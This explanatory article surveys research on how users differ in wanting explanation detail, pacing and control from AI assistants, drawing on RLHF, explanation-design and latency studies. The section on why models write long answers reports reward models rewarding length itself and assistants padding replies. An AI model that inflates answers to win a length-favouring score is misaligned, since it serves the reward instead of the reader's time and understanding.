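# User preferences for explanation detail, pace and control in AI assistants, and how systems accommodate them

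## What preferences about interaction are

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Early assistants mostly answered questions. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a calendar, an email account or a browser. People who give the same assistant the same job often differ in how much explanation they want, how fast and in what steps the work should go, and how much they want to decide along the way. Designers accommodate these differences by giving users settings to adjust or by building systems that infer what each user wants.

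Suppose a user tells an assistant to move a budget review on Thursday at four because it clashes with their daughter's school concert. In this example, Friday at ten is the best free slot no matter which user asks.

Amira just wants the scheduling problem solved. A good assistant moves the meeting without asking her anything, notifies the others and sends her a message she can read in two seconds: "Moved to Friday at 10. Everyone can make it."

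Boris is also happy for the assistant to go ahead without him, but he wants to know why it chose Friday. The assistant gives him the same result and adds that the finance lead is away on Wednesday, no room is free on Friday afternoon, and nobody needs the figures before Monday.

Carla does not let software send messages to her colleagues until she has seen them. Her assistant first asks whether a review meeting can be moved past Thursday. It then proposes Friday at ten, shows her the two-line note to the attendees, and sends it only after she agrees. She wants to go in small steps and make the final decision, but she doesn't care about the assistant's reasons.

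All three end up with the same meeting at the same time. If the assistant had given Carla the reply it gave Amira, it would have done the task correctly, but Carla could still reasonably be annoyed.

### The definition and its hard cases

An interaction preference is a user's preference about how an assistant communicates and acts, rather than what it produces. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes under the term how an assistant talks, how much it explains, when it acts alone or makes contact unprompted, and how it asks for missing information. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why researchers needed the category. Work on personalization used to separate content from presentation, but how an agent behaves while it plans and acts fits under neither.

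A content preference concerns the substance of the result, such as wanting a recipe to be vegetarian. The simplest test for an interaction preference is whether the user would still care about it if the result stayed the same, as Carla would. The test fails for a student who asks for a full worked solution to an equation, because the working is both the explanation and the result.

Ability is what a user knows or can do, and it can lead to the same requests as a preference. A nurse filling in her first tax return asks the assistant to define every term because the terms are new to her, while another user knows them but makes the same request because he likes a walkthrough. The nurse will stop asking once she has learned the terms, so an assistant that has recorded a preference for definitions will then be wrong about her.

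Needs are harder to separate from preferences. A user who asks for short answers because long ones are hard to read has a need as well as a preference. The difference matters when the assistant has something important to add. A serious warning justifies a longer reply to Amira, but this user may not read a longer reply and could miss the warning, so the assistant has to cut something else to make room for it.

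A request can also reflect a passing mood. When Boris is late for a concert and asks for a short answer this time, the assistant learns what he wants for the next five minutes, but probably little about what he will want next week. If he is in the same rush every Thursday afternoon, though, an assistant could reasonably treat short answers then as one of his preferences.

### A preference as a setting with four indices

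Li and colleagues turn the idea into notation. A preference is

$$p_{u,c,a}^{(t)} \in \mathcal{P}_a,$$

the setting that user $u$ wants in context $c$ for attribute $a$ at time $t$, where $\mathcal{P}_a$ is the list of settings that the attribute allows. The attribute "autonomy level", for instance, has three. A *reactive* assistant looks things up freely but asks before each draft, change to a record or outgoing message. A *self-directed* one also drafts and makes routine changes alone, and asks before important changes and anything outgoing. An *autonomous* one does all of it and reports afterwards.

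Carla wants a *reactive* assistant at work but may want an *autonomous* one in her personal life. If the autonomous assistant texts her sister about a surprise party a week early, Carla's preference for her personal life changes to *reactive* too, and the rest of her profile stays the same.

Each user has 28 entries, one for each of 14 attributes in each of two contexts (work and personal). Ten attributes have two settings and four have three, which allows 2¹⁰ × 3⁴ = 82,944 profiles in one context and nearly seven billion across both. Users surely aren't spread evenly across these profiles, but no single way of behaving can suit more than a small fraction of users.

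The 14 attributes fall into four groups: expression style, disclosure, initiative and autonomy, and information flow. The right-hand column below also sorts them by detail, pace and control. *Explanation granularity*, or detail for short, is how long an explanation is, how much knowledge it assumes and how much of the reasoning it shows. *Pace* is the timing of the interaction: how long the user waits, how large each step is, and how often the assistant reports or asks for information. *User control* is how much of the AI's behavior the user decides, approves or can stop.

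| Group | Attribute | What the setting decides | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression style | Tone and formality | Casual, consultative or formal wording | none |
| | Verbosity | Terse or detailed answers | detail |
| | Emotional engagement | Task only, or a response to feelings first | none |
| | Guidance level | Terms and steps assumed or explained | detail |
| Disclosure | Reasoning visibility | Evidence and deciding factor shown or hidden | detail |
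| | Uncertainty expression | Doubts voiced or left out | detail |
| | Process visibility | Silence, a note at start and end, or a report on each step | pace |
| Initiative and autonomy | Autonomy level | Which actions need approval | control |
| | Proactive outreach | Whether the assistant makes contact unprompted | control |
| | Task expansion | Whether it does adjacent work nobody requested | control |
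| | Solution breadth | One recommendation or several options | control, detail |
| | Capability boundary | When blocked, try a workaround or hand back | control |
| Information flow | Information elicitation | Guess, ask everything at once, or ask one thing at a time | pace |
| | Topic management | All topics in one reply, or one by one | pace |

The attributes don't fit perfectly into detail, pace and control. None covers the wait for a reply, which is a large part of pace, or the power to stop an agent halfway through a task. Solution breadth belongs under both detail and control, because several options give Carla more to read and also leave the choice to her.

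The notation records which setting a user wants but not how strongly, so Carla's insistence on approving messages carries the same weight as her mild preference for short replies. Its "work" and "personal" contexts are also too coarse to capture differences that depend on the particular request. In one study that Li and colleagues review, people who could set a chatbot's empathy set it highest for wellbeing and lowest for coding. In another, people found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked for medical history.

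*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction in different terms. Its "behavioral" preferences cover tone, reasoning style and habits of interaction, and its "topical" preferences cover interests and likes. The survey describes behavioral preferences as often stable across tasks, whereas most of the studies behind the 14 attributes found that the better setting varied with the request, the situation or the user's knowledge. If the survey is right, an assistant can learn Carla's behavioral preferences once, but if the studies are the better guide, it has to learn separately how she likes to interact when writing to strangers at work and when ordering groceries.

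### Three dimensions that pull on each other

The dimensions are distinct, since Boris wants reasons without a veto and Carla wants the reverse. In practice, though, changing one often changes another.

More detailed replies take more time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 10-word reply takes under three seconds to read and a 240-word reply takes a minute. The longer reply also takes longer to arrive in full, because a language model produces text piece by piece. Some of this delay is avoidable. *PrefIx* includes a "layered" presentation setting, with the summary first and the rest on demand, which would give Boris his reasons without delaying him when he has no time for them.

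Approval prompts interrupt the user. Suppose that moving the review takes four actions: changing the calendar entry, releasing one room, booking another and notifying the attendees. If Carla has to approve each one, she is interrupted four times, and if she is in another meeting when the second prompt arrives, a one-minute job waits until she is free. *PrefIx* files confirmation under "pace and flow", with three settings (each action, one batch, or none), while the later taxonomy puts autonomy level under initiative. Both placements make sense, since an approval prompt pauses the agent while the user makes a decision. A single prompt listing all four actions would keep Carla's veto and remove three of the stops, but she could no longer see how one action turned out before allowing the next.

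### Where defaults come from, and what changes them

An assistant's default is what it does when the user has not chosen a setting or stated a preference. Even then, its reply has to be some length, and it has to either ask first or proceed without asking.

Developers shape defaults largely through ratings. After a model has learned to continue text, people compare pairs of its replies and pick the better one. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure, developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score, to the pooled judgments, and train the assistant towards high scores. In the usual form, the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

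$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Because the formula has one $r$ for everybody, it assumes that all raters share the same underlying preference, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Amira and Boris have different preferences. The pooling also weights raters unfairly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, RLHF weights each rater by the variance of that rater's choices. On a given pair, someone who picks the shorter reply 60 times in 100 has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while someone who picks it 95 times in 100 has a variance of about 0.05. So the person who can't stand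 long answers counts for less, relative to how strongly they feel, than the person who hardly minds. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already described this bias, with the example of a minority of low-income students who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants (US federal aid for college) and got too little weight.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested the pooling of style preferences with 60 simulated raters, 20 each favouring concise, detailed or technical replies. One shared reward model agreed with the best-served group 56 percent of the time and with the other two about 40 percent. Separate models for clusters of similar raters reached 64 to 73 percent. These results are only an illustration, because the raters were artificial and the shared model's overall score of 47 percent is below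 the 50 percent expected by chance, which suggests that the model's simplicity was partly to blame.

Written principles are another source of defaults. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, has the model critique and revise its own replies against a document the company calls a constitution, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing the behaviour it aims for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a "best guess" for when nobody has specified a preference, and names tone, depth and format among the things users can steer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that its defaults will not work for all users and contexts.

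Defaults also change over time. According to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's copy of the company's notices, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the Spec on October 29, 2026. The same day, it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise for people on the Free and Go plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. The length of an answer can thus depend on the user's subscription when they have expressed no preference.

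An instruction, a setting, memory or further training can change a default for one user. An instruction in the conversation ("shorter, please") works because the model reads it along with the request. A setting, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, does the same for every conversation without retyping. Memory is a store of notes from earlier sessions. The memory system adds to the store after each exchange and, at a later request, puts some or all of it into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Some systems keep one summary file and insert all of it. Others search the store for the entries that best match the new message, so they may miss a note about Carla's dislike of unseen emails when the message is about a budget review. Further training alters the model itself, while the other three methods only add text and leave the model's trained habits in place. Li and colleagues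 found that models explicitly told to be terse often still wrote too much.

### Who makes the change, and on what evidence

In the 1990s, Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk's *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems* set out the distinction that designers still use between adaptable and adaptive systems. An adaptable system lets the user change its behaviour, while an adaptive system changes its own behaviour based on assumptions about the user's needs. The paper describes five arrangements on a spectrum from adaptive to adaptable. For example, an assistant could shorten its replies without telling the user, announce the change before making it, suggest several lengths for the user to choose from, shorten its replies when asked, or leave the user to find and change the setting alone. In one of the paper's examples of adaptivity, a learner keeps requesting a certain level of detail in explanations,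 and the system then supplies that level elsewhere without being asked.

Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say It or Grab It?* that an adaptive system can guess wrong and an adaptable one requires effort from the user. They built a system for mixed-reality displays that falls between the two. Users say in plain language how the interface should behave, and the software works out how to do it. Chat assistants have always allowed something like this, since users can type a complaint about the last answer. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) covers more of the range between adaptable and adaptive with three versions of one chatbot. In the first, the user moves a slider during the conversation. In the second, the system runs a calibration step beforehand, and in the third it adjusts itself in the background according to the sentiment of the user's messages.

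Whether the user moves a slider or the system infers a setting, the change has to rest on some evidence of what the user wants. A stated preference is what users say they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices show. The two can differ. Carla says that she wants to check every outgoing message, but if she approves forty in a row within a second of each appearing, her choices suggest otherwise. Li and colleagues note that users seldom state interaction preferences outright and instead show them through the corrections they make or the shortcuts they let pass, so assistants mostly have to work from choices. These signs are ambiguous, because a user who doesn't object to a long answer may have liked it or may have skipped to the last line.

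Users may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue from sixty years of behavioural research that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Judging harm is different from preferring short answers, and someone who has dealt with a dozen approval prompts in a morning probably does have a view about them. A survey respondent who has never used an agent is more likely to make up a preference when asked how much freedom one should have.

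## How much detail explanations should give

A user who asks an assistant for "more detail" may want a longer answer, one that assumes less knowledge, or the reasons behind the answer. An assistant that always responds by writing more will often miss what the user wanted.

### Length, guidance and visible reasons

These three kinds of detail are *length*, *guidance* (how far a reply explains its terms and steps) and *visible reasons*. A reply can easily have a lot of one and almost none of another.

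Suppose a laptop keeps losing its connection two walls away from the router, and its owner asks which of their two home networks to join. An assistant could answer in ten words: "Use 2.4 GHz, because 5 GHz fades faster through walls." This gives the deciding reason, but it won't help someone who has never heard of 2.4 GHz.

Another reply is five times as long and contains no reasons: "Click the fan-shaped icon in the corner of your screen. A list of network names will open. Your router probably appears twice, once with '5G' at the end of its name. Pick the one without the '5G', type in your usual password, and wait until the icon stops flashing." Anyone can follow these steps, but the reader won't know to switch networks next week in the room beside the router, where the other one would be faster.

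Sometimes the most useful reason an assistant can give is an assumption it made. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 recent models through 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with another model playing the user. When a request left something out, most of the GPT and Claude models tended to state what they were assuming, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gap without mentioning it. In one example, a traveller who relies on public transport books accommodation around an itinerary, then discovers that the plan requires a car. A short note that the plan assumed a car would have helped that traveller more than extra detail about the sights.

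Explaining a subject also differs from explaining the AI's own decision. Whether 5 GHz signals fade faster through walls is a fact about radio, and it doesn't depend on who is explaining it. But when Boris asks why the assistant moved his meeting to Friday, he is asking how the assistant made its choice. If it answers that it avoided Wednesday because the finance lead is away, the explanation can be false even if the finance lead is away that day, because the assistant may have just taken the first free slot it found.

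### Explaining the AI's own decisions

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) divide the quality of such explanations into soundness and completeness. *Soundness*, which they describe as "nothing but the truth", is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the underlying system. *Completeness*, which they describe as "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation describes.

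If the assistant chose Friday by trading off five things against each other but tells Boris about only two of them, its explanation is sound but incomplete. If it mentions all five but presents them as a simple checklist, the explanation is complete but less sound. A designer who wants a simpler explanation can leave things out or simplify what stays in, and the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues suggests that these two choices have different effects.

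The researchers built a music recommender that worked in two stages. It first found 15 people with taste similar to the listener's among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and took artists from their listening. It then used 100 decision trees, each a set of rules about features such as loudness and tempo, to choose songs by those artists. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the system had picked it.

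The soundest explanations showed some of the 100 real decision trees, the medium version showed one tree that approximated them all, and the least sound version showed one rule about a single feature. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many of the similar listeners participants could see, and whether they also got a confidence score and a flowchart of the whole process. They scored each participant's understanding as the number of correct statements about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones.

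| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding of the recommender | Benefit of the explanations relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | High |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Highest |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Low |
| High | Low | Among the worst scores | Low |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to be the best compromise. Instead, the medium version did badly and both of the highly complete versions did well. The people who saw only one rule gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. One of them couldn't understand why the system seemed to use only loudness, and was right to be suspicious, because it also used other features.

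Detail that was true to the system also raised more questions and doubts. Participants who saw the real trees had an average of 7.0 each, compared with 3.3 for the others. The high-soundness, low-completeness group had to work through these trees without a flowchart showing where the trees fitted in, which may be why its members understood so little.

The kind of information seems to have mattered as much as the amount. Half of the participants who correctly described how the system chose artists referred to the flowchart, while only two people mentioned the confidence score. Every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it didn't, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

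Each group had only four or five people, so these are observations rather than measured effects. The participants also had a researcher beside them asking about every song, which gave them much more reason to read the explanations than Amira has when she moves a meeting. The result is also hard to apply to today's assistants. Kulesza and colleagues could copy the real decision trees onto paper, whereas a language model's account of its reasons is more generated text, with no guarantee that it describes what produced the answer. A longer explanation from such a model may be more complete without being any sounder.

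### When more information loses trust

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), a field experiment in an online course, found that adding information can undo the benefit of a shorter explanation. The 103 learners in the study had written an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other students. The software adjusted the grades statistically because some students grade more harshly than others.

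Each learner saw one of three explanations of their grade. The shortest gave the grade and identified the learner's peers as its source. The second also mentioned an adjustment for the graders' bias and accuracy, and named the statistical procedure. The third added the individual grades and showed how the adjustment turned them into the final grade. On the same page, learners answered questions about how fair, accurate and understandable the grading was and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

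| Account of the grade | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the other learners |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus an explanation of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners given the shortest explanation, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Explaining the adjustment eliminated this difference, but adding the individual grades brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

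The result is weaker than this slogan suggests. A little over half of the change in the gap came from disappointed learners trusting the system more, and the rest from the other learners trusting it less. Kizilcec treats the drop among the other learners as noise because their trust did not differ significantly between the three accounts. But the groups were small, and the tests he reports compare disappointed learners with the others who saw the same account, not with disappointed learners who saw a different one.

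The three accounts differed in content as well as length. The second told learners that the software had corrected for harsh graders, which someone with a disappointing grade would want to hear. The third showed them the raw grades again. Kizilcec suggests that this may have drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result, or may simply have confused them. Learners did say they understood the system better with the second account than with the third. If either explanation is right, a longer account of the procedure alone might have done no harm.

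The more useful finding for an assistant is probably that the amount of explanation mattered mainly to people who hadn't got what they expected. Boris may want reasons every time, but even Amira is likely to want them when her assistant unexpectedly moves a meeting to seven in the morning.

For *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built a system that recommended tweets to researchers based on their publications. The basic explanation highlighted the user's interests in the tweet and gave a similarity score. One click opened a chart comparing each interest with each keyword in the tweet, and another opened a walkthrough of the algorithm. Thirty-one people rated all three levels. Of the 26 who commented on having several levels, 23 found it helpful to choose between them. One wrote, "when something goes wrong, I might be interested in more detailed explanations". Nine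 participants thought the walkthrough might be too much for a normal user.

In a companion paper, *Explaining User Models with Different Levels of Detail for Transparent Recommendation* (2022), Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues asked what appear to be the same 31 people about explanations of the interest profile behind the recommendations. Participants rated the basic version as the most efficient, whatever their personal characteristics. Satisfaction varied more from person to person, and people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, preferred the most detailed version. Several complaints about the detailed explanations were about their design more than the amount of information. People disliked that the walkthrough used made-up example values instead of their own data, and some couldn't read the small lettering.

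Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, also found that no style of explanation was best overall, across a wider range of decisions that included loan refusals, medical diagnoses and film recommendations. They compared complete explanations, which list all the causes of a decision, with selective ones, which might tell a rejected loan applicant only what would have to change for the bank to say yes. How much people valued each style depended on who they were and which decision was being explained.

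Whether details arrive all at once or in steps may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a study of 32 people, tested explanations of the data behind a property recommendation tool. Participants saw either a summary or the full details, either all at once or in steps they controlled, and then wrote a critique of the tool. The best critiques came from people who got the full details in steps, and they reported about as much mental effort as those who read a summary. Full details shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary did. With only about eight people per version, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. If the advantage is real, explanations that seem too detailed are sometimes just showing too much at once.

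### Explaining a subject to novices and experts

When an assistant explains a subject, the right amount of guidance depends on what the reader already knows. In educational psychology, Kalyuga and colleagues (2003) described the *expertise reversal effect*, in which instruction that helps beginners stops helping, or even does harm, as they learn more.

The theory starts from the limits of working memory. A beginner who has to solve a geometry problem must look for a method while keeping track of the problem. A worked solution removes the search for a method and leaves more attention for understanding the steps. A more advanced student already has a method, but still has to read the worked solution and match each line to what they know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing.

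*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) recounts one of the experiments behind the theory. Students took a test on coordinate geometry, then either studied worked examples or practised on problems, and then took another test. Students who knew little did significantly better after worked examples. For students who knew more, the kind of instruction made no significant difference, so the benefit of worked examples disappeared with expertise but did not turn into harm.

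An assistant can explain its terms to everybody unless unnecessary guidance actually harms experts, rather than just not helping them. If it does, the assistant has to work out how much each user knows about each subject before it answers.

*I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of online shopping, supports the second possibility. It tested versions of a digital adviser with novices and experts. One version sorted the laptops' technical attributes into broad performance categories, and another also explained what each attribute does. Novices reported learning significantly more with the added explanations, and mentioned one kind of confusion only about half as often. Experts' perceptions did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers had expected the explanations to get in the experts' way, and suggest that they were short and orderly enough for experts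 to skim. They recommend a single interface that shows the extra information to everyone. However, they did not measure mental effort directly, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the explanations had no drawbacks for experts.

*Know Your Audience* (2024) did find that complex summaries of scientific work suited people who knew more about the topic, even when those summaries included original scientific text. Plain summaries suited people who knew very little, and readers familiar with the topic skipped more of the plain summaries than of the complex ones. The study recommends using the plainest language only for people who know very little.

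These two results conflict less than they seem to. The laptop adviser added explanations to the technical information, while the plain summaries often left out information that the complex ones contained. An expert can easily skip a definition but can't recover a finding that the writer removed to keep the text simple. Readers who skip a plain summary may be bored by it, or may have noticed that it lacks what they were looking for.

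Even experts can want definitions, because they may not know how a particular system uses a word. In *Explainable agency* (2024), defence experts compared simpler and more complex explanations of a system's conclusions, including one about illegal fishing. They objected to explanations that repeated facts or spelled out trivial steps in the reasoning, but they generally liked the definitions in footnotes, and most used them to confirm what they already believed. One expert pointed out that the technical definition of "illegal fishing activities" needn't involve any fish, which was far from obvious but necessary to understand the conclusion.

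Extra explanation may hinder experts more when they are busy with another task. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), expert teams worked on a task alongside an AI agent. The 14 teams or participants without explanations of the agent's behaviour scored 125 on average, and the 24 with explanations scored 114. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9 times in 100 if the explanations had no effect, so it is only weak evidence of harm. Still, someone who can skim a definition on a shopping page plausibly has less attention to spare in the middle of a task.

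When an explanation leaves terms undefined, novices may not notice what they have missed, and so have no reason to ask for a definition. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) reports on a study of 6,700 people by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and a doctoral student, who found that jargon in scientific explanations can support "illusions of understanding".

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) recommends that assistants give experts dense, "telegraphic" replies without any basic explanation. This advice is based on a theory of how people develop skills, not on experts' reactions to such replies. Taken together, the studies of readers support a simpler approach for written answers, which is to keep the technical content and explain it in a few words. For example, "Use the 2.4 GHz network (the one without '5G' in its name)" would work for both a network engineer and someone who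 has never opened the router's settings.

### Why models write long answers

Many assistants add far more than a few words. Part of the reason is the reward model, which scores replies during training based on raters' choices.

Longer replies often contain more useful information, so raters often choose them. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward length itself. Suppose it scores the longer of two equally helpful replies 0.2 higher. It then predicts that a rater will choose the longer reply with probability σ(0.2), or about 55 percent, where σ is the logistic function. The difference is small, but it favors longer replies on every question. Training the assistant towards higher scores therefore pushes it to write more, even when the extra text adds nothing.

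*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on this, starting with Shen and colleagues' 2023 finding that reward models can give longer replies systematically higher scores even when the length doesn't make them more helpful. Li and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2024) for the resulting habit of favouring long responses. The language models that some developers and researchers use in place of human raters have the same bias. In an extreme case, Chiang and Lee (2024) found that model judges tended to prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

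Longer answers can deserve their higher ratings. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that longer responses win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. Ratings aren't the only cause of long answers, however. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models write more when they are uncertain, and that their wordier answers are often less accurate. A long reply to a simple question can therefore be a sign of uncertainty or error, although it may look thorough to the reader.

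To measure the excess, Borisov and colleagues created YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many more characters a model used. The prompts include factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages too unclear to answer, such as "42", where the ideal reply is a brief request for clarification. The researchers averaged each model's median excess across the three categories. The results below are for six of the 76 models.

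| Model | Average excess (characters) | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The least wordy model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Developers' choices seem to matter much more than a model's age or ability. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers can change reply length quickly, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's free users in October 2026.

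A single figure for a model also leaves out large differences between its responses. GPT-5 added about nine characters when answering a factual question, but 273 when it should have asked what the user meant. Gemini 3 Flash responded to "42" with a survey of the number's role in science, baseball and popular culture. The user needed a clarifying question, so even a much shorter survey would have been the wrong reply.

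The excess seems less serious when measured in reading time than in characters. At four words a second and about six characters per word, including the space, the 97 extra characters from Claude Opus 4.5 take about four seconds to read, and those from GLM-4.5 take about a minute.

The scoring also treats every additional word as waste, though some are useful. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. A user who expected the Sahara might well have thought the answer was wrong without that explanation. Of the three kinds of detail, YapBench measures length and gives no credit for guidance or reasons that a reader would have wanted.

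### What a longer answer costs the reader

Whether an assistant should add detail before anyone asks for it depends on how many users need it and how much trouble it is to ask. In an invented example, users read four words a second, so a 60-word answer takes 15 seconds to read and a 300-word answer takes 75. The long answer covers everything, but some users who get the short one have to ask a follow-up question. They spend 30 seconds typing the question and waiting, then 60 reading the other 240 words, which adds 90 seconds in total.

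If $p$ is the share of users who need the follow-up, the short answer takes less time on average when

$$15 + 90p < 75,$$

which means when $p$ is less than two thirds. So even if half of all users need more than the short answer gives them, starting with it saves time overall: the average is 60 seconds instead of 75. The half who ask do lose out, since they spend 105 seconds, and a user who nearly always asks would be better served by the long answer from the start.

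Skimming favors the long answer. If experts can get through it in 30 seconds instead of 75, the short answer is faster only when fewer than one in six of them need a follow-up. This may be part of why the experts in the laptop study didn't seem to mind the extra explanations. Listeners can't skim. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a voice assistant takes 24 seconds to give the short answer and two minutes to give the long one. With the same 30-second delay before a follow-up, the short answer is faster unless more than about three quarters of listeners need a follow-up.

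A short first answer is even more attractive if the user can press a button to reveal the remaining 240 words. If pressing it takes two seconds, a user who wants everything spends 77 seconds instead of 75. But the button helps only if the assistant has correctly guessed what kind of detail the user is missing. Someone who doesn't know what 2.4 GHz means will get little from 240 words on how walls absorb radio waves.

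The calculation also depends on people knowing when they need more. Suppose one user in 20 needs a warning that is only in the long answer, doesn't realize it, and loses an hour. The average loss is then 180 seconds per user, three times the 60 seconds that the short answer saves each reader. The assistant could avoid most of this loss by putting the warning in the first 60 words and cutting something else.

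## Pace, waiting and step size

A user who finds an assistant too slow may be unhappy with the time it takes to read an answer, wait for it to start, answer the assistant's questions, or work through a long job piece by piece.

### Four things called pace

Suppose Amira asks an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The *delay* is how long she waits before anything appears on her screen. The *text speed* is how fast the words then appear. The *step size* is how much of the plan the assistant sends at once, such as the whole weekend or only Saturday morning. If the assistant spends several minutes searching for hotels, the *frequency* is how often, if ever, it reports its progress and asks her questions.

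A single setting from slow to fast couldn't cover how quickly an assistant replies, how much it delivers at once, how long it takes to finish a task, and how often it interrupts with questions. A cook following a recipe wants immediate replies but only one step at a time. A manager who requests a market report in the evening may not care if it takes all night, as long as the assistant delivers it all at once and doesn't send questions in the meantime.

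Text speed matters least to people who read the whole answer. Language models produce text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. At 25 tokens a second, text appears at about 19 words a second, nearly five times as fast as most people read. A 300-word answer is complete after 16 seconds but takes 75 seconds to read, so once the text starts, reading speed determines when the reader finishes. Doubling the text speed would save this reader no time, while cutting the delay before the first token from 20 seconds to 2 would save 18 seconds.

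Text speed matters to someone who wants to copy a finished email or skip to the last line, because they have to wait for the end. Doubling the speed would save them 8 seconds on the same answer.

The technical name for the delay before an answer starts is *time to first token*. It can be long because many models work through the problem first, and some assistants let users choose how much of this work the model does.

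### What people make of a delay

Designers of earlier software relied on three rough limits for response time, which *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) traces through decades of research. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within about 1 second lets users keep their train of thought, and after about 10 seconds their attention starts to drift. In one study, adding half a second to every action in a data-visualization tool made people explore less of the data and notice less in it. People are more patient in conversation, where they expect pauses.

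These limits come from systems where a longer wait didn't produce a better result. A language model might reply slowly because it is doing more work, so users could reasonably judge the delay differently.

Tan and colleagues tested this with 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant did three short tasks with GPT-4o. About half had creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or thinking of ways to keep distracted students working. The rest had advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The software held back every reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, keeping the same delay throughout for each participant, and then released it at 25 tokens a second.

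| Delay | Participants who noticed a delay | Average rating for thoughtfulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 66% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 6.11 |

People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated them as less thoughtful than people who waited longer, although the same model wrote all the replies. They also rated them as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The delay made no significant difference to the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust. Because seven ratings were tested, the fairly weak result for usefulness could easily be chance, but the result for thoughtfulness is firmer.

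Participants sent about as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one. The type of task mattered more. They sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks. Whatever the delay, they rarely edited a prompt or asked for a new version of a reply.

The researchers asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45 percent said it made little or no difference, and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, including one person in the 20-second group who wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Only 7 percent described the delay as frustrating or disruptive.

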